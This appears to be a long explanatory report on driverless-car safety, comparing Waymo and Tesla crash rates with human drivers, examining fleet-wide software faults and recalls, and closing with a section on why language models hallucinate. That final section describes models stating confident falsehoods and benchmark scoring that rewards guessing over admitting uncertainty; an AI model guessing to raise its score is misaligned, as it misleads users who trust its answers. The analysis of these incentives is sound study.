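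Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists seven metropolitan areas. Tesla had begun running cars without a safety monitor in six of them, all in Texas and Florida, but a driver still supervised every car in the seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area. The Cybercab started carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. By the end of that month, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a human driver, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about four days.

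Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week that autumn, roughly half as many as Waymo provides now. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. All these services may have grown in the year or more since then.

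The safety of other driverless fleets is much harder to judge than Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the other American operators don't volunteer their driverless mileage. U.S. federal reporting rules don't cover the fleets in China.

### Making the comparison fair

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions over 33.3 million miles in California, or 6.0 per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's first four cities have about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets. A direct comparison would put Waymo's crash rate about 50% above the human rate.

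The mistake is in the reporting threshold, because California's count includes any contact, however slight. Teoh and colleagues read the reports on 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police about 64 of them, or 17%. Applying that share to the California figure gives about 1.0 such crashes per million miles, a quarter of the human rate.

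Researchers can deal with the threshold by reading the reports one at a time, as Teoh and colleagues did, or by counting only outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as an airbag going off. Counting towed cars works badly because operators tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is trivial. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 federal reports in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually the one hit.

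Human crash rates also need adjusting. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the period Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the cities studied. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes, so researchers can divide the police count of those crashes by 0.68, which raises the human rate by almost half.

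Crowded streets produce more crashes per mile, and state reporting rules also affect recorded crash rates. Arizona's damage threshold for reporting a crash was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which makes drivers in Phoenix look somewhat worse than they are.

Empty cars are the hardest thing to adjust for. A car with a human driver always contains somebody who could get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's study had nobody inside. Jang compared crashes that involved a tow, an airbag or at least a suspected minor injury. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless share was 44% when the car had passengers and 14% when it was empty, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between human and driverless crashes.

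Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and the pedestrian figures support it, because an empty car can hurt a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

### The Insurance Institute's study

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so it is more independent of Waymo than most researchers in this field. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports and removed duplicates, many of which existed because GM and Cruise had both reported the same crash. From the remaining 977, they dropped incidents that happened on private property, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. That left 736 crashes, of which 159 were serious enough that someone might have called the police. Waymo's cars were in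 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 900,509 crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 203 crashes.

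| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 270% higher |
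| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

The intervals for single cities are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact. Austin's result is based on too few crashes to show whether Waymo was safer than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there, about as many as human drivers would have had over the same distance, but its true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

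The result depends on which crashes the researchers thought someone would report. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they included the doubtful crashes in Waymo's count. To check their judgements, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them for 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably overcounted the crashes.

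Their own numbers don't quite support that. Most crashes fell into the last group, so even 16% of it is many crashes. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the crashes, not 64, and Waymo's rate was about 59% below the human rate. Police may also be more likely to come when a crash involves a robotaxi than when it involves two ordinary cars, which would make 83 too high, but Waymo's advantage is large either way.

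### Waymo's own results

Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons as the mileage has grown. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at junctions, where collisions with other vehicles that injured someone were 96% rarer (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more common than among human drivers.

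Waymo now updates the figures on a public page, and the latest version covers data through June 2026. The crash counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the page's overall percentages. The intervals are again rough and treat the human crash rate as exact.

| Crashes with | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
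| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer | 63% to 92% |

Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, so three more would have doubled it.

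These figures also depend heavily on the human crash rate Waymo chose. For San Francisco, its page lists a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's figure for that area, after the same correction for unreported crashes, would be about 1.9. The two sources differ less in Austin, and after correction they agree almost exactly in Phoenix, at about 2.0, and in Los Angeles, at about 2.5.

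The likely reason is that the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay. Waymo starts from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, which are often dense and crash-prone. Waymo's method is probably better because it compares more similar streets, but it needs good estimates of how far people drive in each small district, which are hard to make. Using the institute's human crash rates for the four cities it studied would lower the estimated overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 70%, which seems a sensible lower figure.

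### Which crashes disappeared

Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at junctions. Human drivers would have had about 404 of these over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's cars had 15. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes, where people typically run off the road or hit a pole, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers. Many human crashes of both kinds happen because the driver is speeding, drunk, asleep or looking at a phone.

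Rear-end collisions fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, since a car can't do much about the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. The study found slightly more crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, but there were only three, and Waymo's later figures indicate fewer than human drivers have.

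Jang's study compares the share of crashes of each type, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every operator. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were a quarter to a half as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was similarly low. In rear-end collisions, automated cars were the rear vehicle about once for every eight times they were the front vehicle. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, so the pattern may not be limited to Waymo, though the interval is wide. Because the study compares only shares, it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall than human drivers.

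Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the operators' written descriptions of crashes, and the results suggest caution in relying on company reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of them that way, even though it was instructed to go by the points of contact. Its classifications tended to follow the operators' accounts, so Jang used the contact records for the rear-end result.

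Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to count liability claims, which other people make against the car's owner for damage or injury. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property claims were 76% below the human rate and there were no injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, there were nine property claims and two injury claims, according to Jang's earlier paper on insurance pricing. Human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

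The larger insurance study also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars, which have better brakes and more warning systems. The reductions in claims hardly changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer cars alone don't explain Waymo's advantage. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Waymo staff co-wrote the study.

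### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all of these studies use mileage that Waymo supplied. Overstating it would make the cars look safer, but for the institute's 64 crashes to match the human rate, Waymo would need to have roughly tripled the true figure, from about 16 million miles to 50 million. Unreported crashes seem a more realistic worry, though failing to report them would break federal rules, and the people in the other car would usually know about the crash.

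A crash counts in these comparisons only if something touched the Waymo car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo taxi and hits a cyclist, Waymo's total would not include the crash, and a police record would not list the taxi as a vehicle involved. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it may miss more crashes for a fleet whose cars stop in odd places.

The averages also combine results from years of different software versions. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and that recent driving dominates anyway. Its cars did drive more than 90 million of the miles in the first half of 2026. But averaging over so many miles can hide brief problems. If a bad release doubled the rate of injury crashes for four weeks, it would add about ten crashes to a total of 183, too few to notice in the overall rate.

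The results cover only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, though the service operates in 14 cities. Waymo has begun driving on freeways, with interruptions, but says it has too few miles there for a comparison. Crashes at freeway speeds are more often fatal, and a car that stops in its lane is in much more danger. The figures also include no significant driving in snow, and they don't adjust for the time of day.

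"Human drivers" here means everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or exhausted. That is the right comparison for judging whether a city would have fewer crashes if Waymo cars replaced some ordinary ones. A sober, careful person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo needs a comparison with sober, careful drivers, but no one has good data on how far such people drive.

Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of MIT as saying it is still unknown whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. Evidence since then makes that hard to maintain for the average driver on city streets, but Zipper has a point about trips, because robotaxis also drive without riders. Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second, so each passenger mile took about 1.9 miles of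 driving. If the share is the same elsewhere, the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile is about 66% rather than 82%, or about 43% with the institute's human rates. This calculation is harsh on Waymo because human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

Nobody can yet say whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. RAND's simplest test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but at least two fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him and drove off. The Waymo does not seem to have been at fault in either crash. Both still count, because statistics of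 this kind include every crash regardless of fault, for human drivers as well as driverless cars.

At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers on surface streets, Waymo's mileage would have produced about six fatal crashes. If the correct total is two, a fleet no safer than people would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Six is probably too high an estimate, because almost half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and fewer people die on slow roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately and groups them with serious injuries, where the evidence is much better.

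### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. Teoh and colleagues report that the child was nine and had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child. It estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo has used this kind of model for years. The modeled driver is sober and already looking at the danger, a higher standard than the average driver meets.

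The claim is plausible. With hard braking, starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier would reduce the speed at impact from 14 miles an hour to 6, and a computer can easily react that much faster than a person. The slower impact would also have less than a fifth of the energy.

But the model driver in this comparison was also going 17 miles an hour, and a careful driver passing double-parked cars outside a school might already have been going slower. On Waymo's own figures, a car going about one mile an hour slower would have stopped before it reached the child. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour would have been enough to stop it from just under 16 (17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9).

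Waymo's comparison therefore tests only the car's reaction, which was probably good, and not whether the car should have been going that fast there. Koopman raised the same issue when he criticized the Cruise car, which accelerated while a woman was still in the crosswalk. Under the reasonable driver standard he and Widen proposed, the approach speed would matter at least as much as the braking.

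### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that its taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Those miles were part of a total of 2.5 million driven with paying customers, and a safety monitor was in the car for most of that total.

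Tesla had no incidents in 0.38 million miles, so by the formula for a clean record, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/0.38, or 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with a fleet much safer than human drivers, but also with one that crashes twice as often. A fleet as safe as Austin's drivers would have a 27% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a crash. Tesla would have needed about 860,000 miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe.

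This assumes "notable" means any crash that people would report to the police. If Tesla left out some of those, its record is even weaker. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that the service often kept to outlying areas, where driving may be easier than in a city centre.

Tesla's earlier record, with safety monitors in the cars, was worse. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counted 14 crashes between June 2025 and January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. The news site Electrek estimated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* (2026). Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so its taxis appeared to crash four times as often as human drivers.

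Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because 14 crashes are enough to put the true figure between about 34,000 and 104,000 miles per crash. Different definitions of a crash could explain some of it, since Tesla's figure for human drivers may not use the same threshold as the federal reports. But the monitors were there to prevent crashes, so the software might have crashed more often without them. Newer software may well be better.

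Tesla had reached 2 million driverless miles by the end of September. If its cars had no police-reportable crash in that distance, their crash rate would be below 1.5 per million miles with 95% confidence, less than half the human rate in Austin. To make that case, Tesla would have to say what it counts as notable and publish its driverless mileage city by city, as Waymo does.

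## Errors repeated across a whole fleet, 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways despite their low crash rate, mainly because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. A crash rate is an average over millions of miles, so it can stay low even when many cars make the same dangerous mistake in the same place on the same night.

### A thousand identical drivers

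A shared failure, which engineers call a "common-mode failure", is one fault that appears in every copy of a system because they all run the same software.

Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet the same unfamiliar road layout, and each has a 1% chance of handling it badly. The expected number of errors is 10, whether or not the drivers err independently. If they do, the actual number will be between 4 and 16 about 95% of the time, and 100 errors will practically never happen. If the drivers are exact copies in identical circumstances, there is a 99% chance that nobody errs and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

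Real fleets fall between these extremes, because two cars with the same software still arrive at different speeds and in different light. If *n* drivers each have an error chance of *p*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the number of errors is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from about 3, the value for independent drivers, to about 32.

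Errors that happen at the same time can do more harm than the same number spread out. One taxi stuck at a junction delays a few people, but 300 stuck at once can hold up ambulances across a city.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

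The software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features were harmless until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how another part of the software predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet had that release by mid-September. The new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved off to clear the path, committing a traffic offence.

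The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions.

Waymo had taken about four weeks to release the faulty software widely, but a gradual release can easily miss a fault this rare. Suppose the fault caused 20 known incidents in eight weeks across the whole fleet, or 2.5 a week. A four-week trial on 5% of the cars would produce half an incident on average, and none 61% of the time.

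The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing. The Austin district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

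On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the correction. The agency has not concluded that the correction failed, and the later incidents may have another cause. Outsiders can't judge how large the problem is because NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small website that read the filing.

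Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records it and follows up. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally very often, and Waymo's cars may well have been no worse per bus. Its safety board considered the human rate before deciding on the recall. A parent in Austin could still reasonably object that one company had installed the same mistake in 3,067 cars, while careless human drivers err individually.

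### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. Waymo reported no injuries.

The sensors and software had detected the danger, but the car responded to it wrongly, which makes this a different kind of mistake from a confident error. Waymo did not explain why the software kept the car moving, though stopping completely on a fast road has its own risks, and designers have to weigh those against the risks of continuing.

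Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars, and was still developing the permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but a car that encountered one the forecasts missed would still be running the same software as before.

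### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut spread across much of San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. By nightfall, stationary Waymo cars were blocking many junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Some were waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said three days later, in an explanation Brooks quotes, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the requests for confirmation had arrived in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog.

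Neither Waymo nor Brooks mentions any injury. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves so they would not obstruct emergency vehicles.

The backlog is a standard queueing problem. Waymo didn't disclose how many people were answering requests, so the staffing and request rates here are invented, and the fleet of 1,000 cars is Brooks's guess. If 20 people are on duty and each request takes half a minute on average, they can answer 40 a minute. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the staff are close to full capacity, the average wait in minutes is roughly 1 divided by the number of additional requests they could answer per minute.

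| Requests per minute | Spare capacity per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Almost no wait |
| 39 | 1 | Average wait of about 1 minute |
| 39.9 | 0.1 | Average wait of about 10 minutes |
| 60 | None | Backlog grows by 20 every minute |

In the last row, the waiting time grows without limit. After half an hour, 600 requests are in the queue and a new one waits 15 minutes. After an hour, the wait is 30 minutes.

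The queue in a real fleet eventually stops growing, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. If 1,000 moving cars send 60 requests a minute, 667 will send 40, which is the most the staff can handle. The queue therefore levels off once about 333 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped in the road, each for about eight minutes.

On an ordinary day, self-driving cars need help for unrelated reasons, so the number of requests stays close enough to its average for a company to plan staffing around it. If requests average 20 a minute, random variation would almost never push them to 40. A power cut makes every car in the area need help for the same reason at the same time. Human drivers also slow each other down at traffic lights that have lost power, but they don't have to wait for a shared office to respond.

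Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about a power cut, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". The alternative was to hire enough people for the worst day, who would have had nothing to do most of the time. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when the service was small. Brooks compares the check to a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before a large launch, and suspects that Waymo is solving the problem by removing a safety feature.

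Whether he is right depends on how often the checks caught a mistake, and Waymo has not published that figure. If the cars had requested checks at half of the 7,000 crossings, and one check in 500 had stopped a car from pulling out dangerously, dropping the checks would have allowed seven dangerous moves that day. If the staff almost always approved what the car already planned to do, the checks added delay and very little safety. Only another large power cut will show whether the new arrangement works under load.

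### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The table shows what happened at closed lanes and construction zones. The spring entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn entries come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date, 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
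|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June |
| 16 to 29 June | | All 3,871 recalled cars received new software, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June |
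| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more | California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars |

Waymo said that in the May entries, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which a rule against blocking a bus overrode the rule to remain stopped. One passenger said their car sped up despite construction signs and police lights, and feared they were about to die. Waymo offered three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

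The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures in advance and expanded what remote staff could do for a car that entered one. Remote help depends on staff answering quickly, and seven cars entering closed lanes in one day could all need help at about the same time.

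According to Sataua, Waymo gradually restored freeway rides for passengers starting in late July. Waymo had told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume a month earlier, so the cars may have driven without passengers in the first weeks.

In early November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Sataua gives the DMV's date as 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts the incident in the previous week, which would better fit the three incidents of 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past a police "traffic break" and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash (Hogan,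 *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

The DMV decided that Waymo's driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order applies to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. By 17 November Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

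Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents. By the earlier method for clean records, 11 entries without an injury let us conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of hurting someone is below about 24% per entry. Even that limit is too favorable to Waymo, because the calculation treats the entries as independent and several cars went into the same closure. With evidence this weak, the DMV had good reason not to wait for more data.

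The November recall has no permanent remedy yet. For now Waymo keeps its driverless cars off freeways, and by early December neither California nor Waymo had announced a return. Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the first, also covering all 4,488 cars, for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Unlike the first, it followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's signals, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars for that fault on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

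### Repairing every car at once

Hogan expects Waymo to get through its problems "recall by recall", and there is good reason for his optimism. On the day of the flood, Waymo changed where its whole fleet could drive, and in June it replaced the software in 3,871 cars within two weeks. No government could retrain all its human drivers that fast, and it would have to repeat the lesson for new drivers every year.

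Some of the repairs also seem to have lasted, though the evidence is weak. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, three of Waymo's earlier recalls concerned low-speed collisions with gates and chains, collisions with utility poles, and the handling of towed vehicles. The later recalls dealt with other faults.

The construction-zone repair worked much less well. Waymo told NHTSA in June that the new software would deal with construction zones, but its cars kept driving into closed lanes after freeway driving resumed. The company recorded 13 such entries in the roughly six months between the start of public freeway rides and the May pause, and 11 more in the four and a half months after the restart, a little over two a month in both periods. The rate per mile may have fallen, since the fleet was larger in the autumn and Waymo hasn't published how far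 it drove on freeways. The causes may also have been partly different.

Errors involving utility poles may be easier to fix than those involving closed lanes, because poles look much alike. Recognizing a closed lane depends on understanding what a road crew means by its cones, signs and parked trucks, which every crew sets out a little differently. Hogan makes a similar point about police officers and traffic breaks, which he sees as part of the social side of driving. Training on the last seven mistakes may not prevent an eighth that looks different. Updates also spread faults as efficiently as repairs, and the school bus fault was introduced by an update.

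Crash averages would be slow to reveal these errors. If Waymo's cars had also injured ten road workers in ten separate crashes by June 2026, the company's reported reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%, though road workers would have had good reason to want the cars off the road.

The ban may also cause some injuries, because some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now drive themselves or ride with a human driver. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for anyone to know yet whether the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents.

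Waymo will also need a long time to show that its next repair works. Eleven incidents in the 138 days from 25 June to 9 November is one every 12 or 13 days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, Waymo would need about 38 days of the same amount of freeway driving without an incident. Showing a tenfold improvement would take more than a year. Because the incidents came in clusters, the periods needed are actually longer. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but if that test fleet drives a tenth as far each day, each period would be ten times as long. The company will therefore have to rely heavily on simulations and staged closures, and the DMV will have to decide how much to trust them.

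## Why language models make confident errors, and how often

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make confident errors, as driverless cars do. They sometimes produce false sentences that read just like true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods "hallucinations".

### How a fluent falsehood comes about

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict tokens in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Grammar, style and famous facts recur constantly in that text, so the model learns them well, but an obscure person's birthday may appear once or not at all.

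If someone asks for a little-known person's birthday, the model has learned that a date should come next but has little reason to prefer any particular one. If it spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, whichever one it wrote would have a 0.3% chance of being right. The reader sees only the date, which looks as certain as Einstein's birthday would. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

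Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because models receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models can also repeat mistakes in their training text.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. They compare writing with the simpler job of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it is above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods.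 They prove that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

share of falsehoods written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − (number of valid answers / number of false answers) − *δ*

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is only about half a percentage point. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's own writing that is above the threshold and the share of the training text that is. If *δ* is close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements must make errors in at least 19.5% of the ones it writes.

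Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If *δ* were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty, so training should remove most of the gap. The same penalty, −ln(*p*), made recognition networks overconfident after they had learned all their training examples, but language models never reach that point. Consistent with this, OpenAI's 2023 tests on multiple-choice questions found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training.

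Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern, using the Turing and Good method described earlier for unsafe situations on the road. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum is lower because the proof subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. It is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with 1 million.

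Finished products do not have to make these errors. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never write a falsehood, but it would poorly imitate the text that language models are trained on, which seldom contains "I don't know". Developers can move a model toward this behavior after pretraining, in a second stage of training that rewards some answers over others.

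### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think that confident errors survive this second stage largely because of how people mark models' answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a model that guesses may gain a point at no risk of losing one. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than an answer containing a falsehood.

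Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets 10 right and scores 70, so it ranks higher despite giving 30 false answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, its average score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average. The model would do better to abstain, which scores zero.

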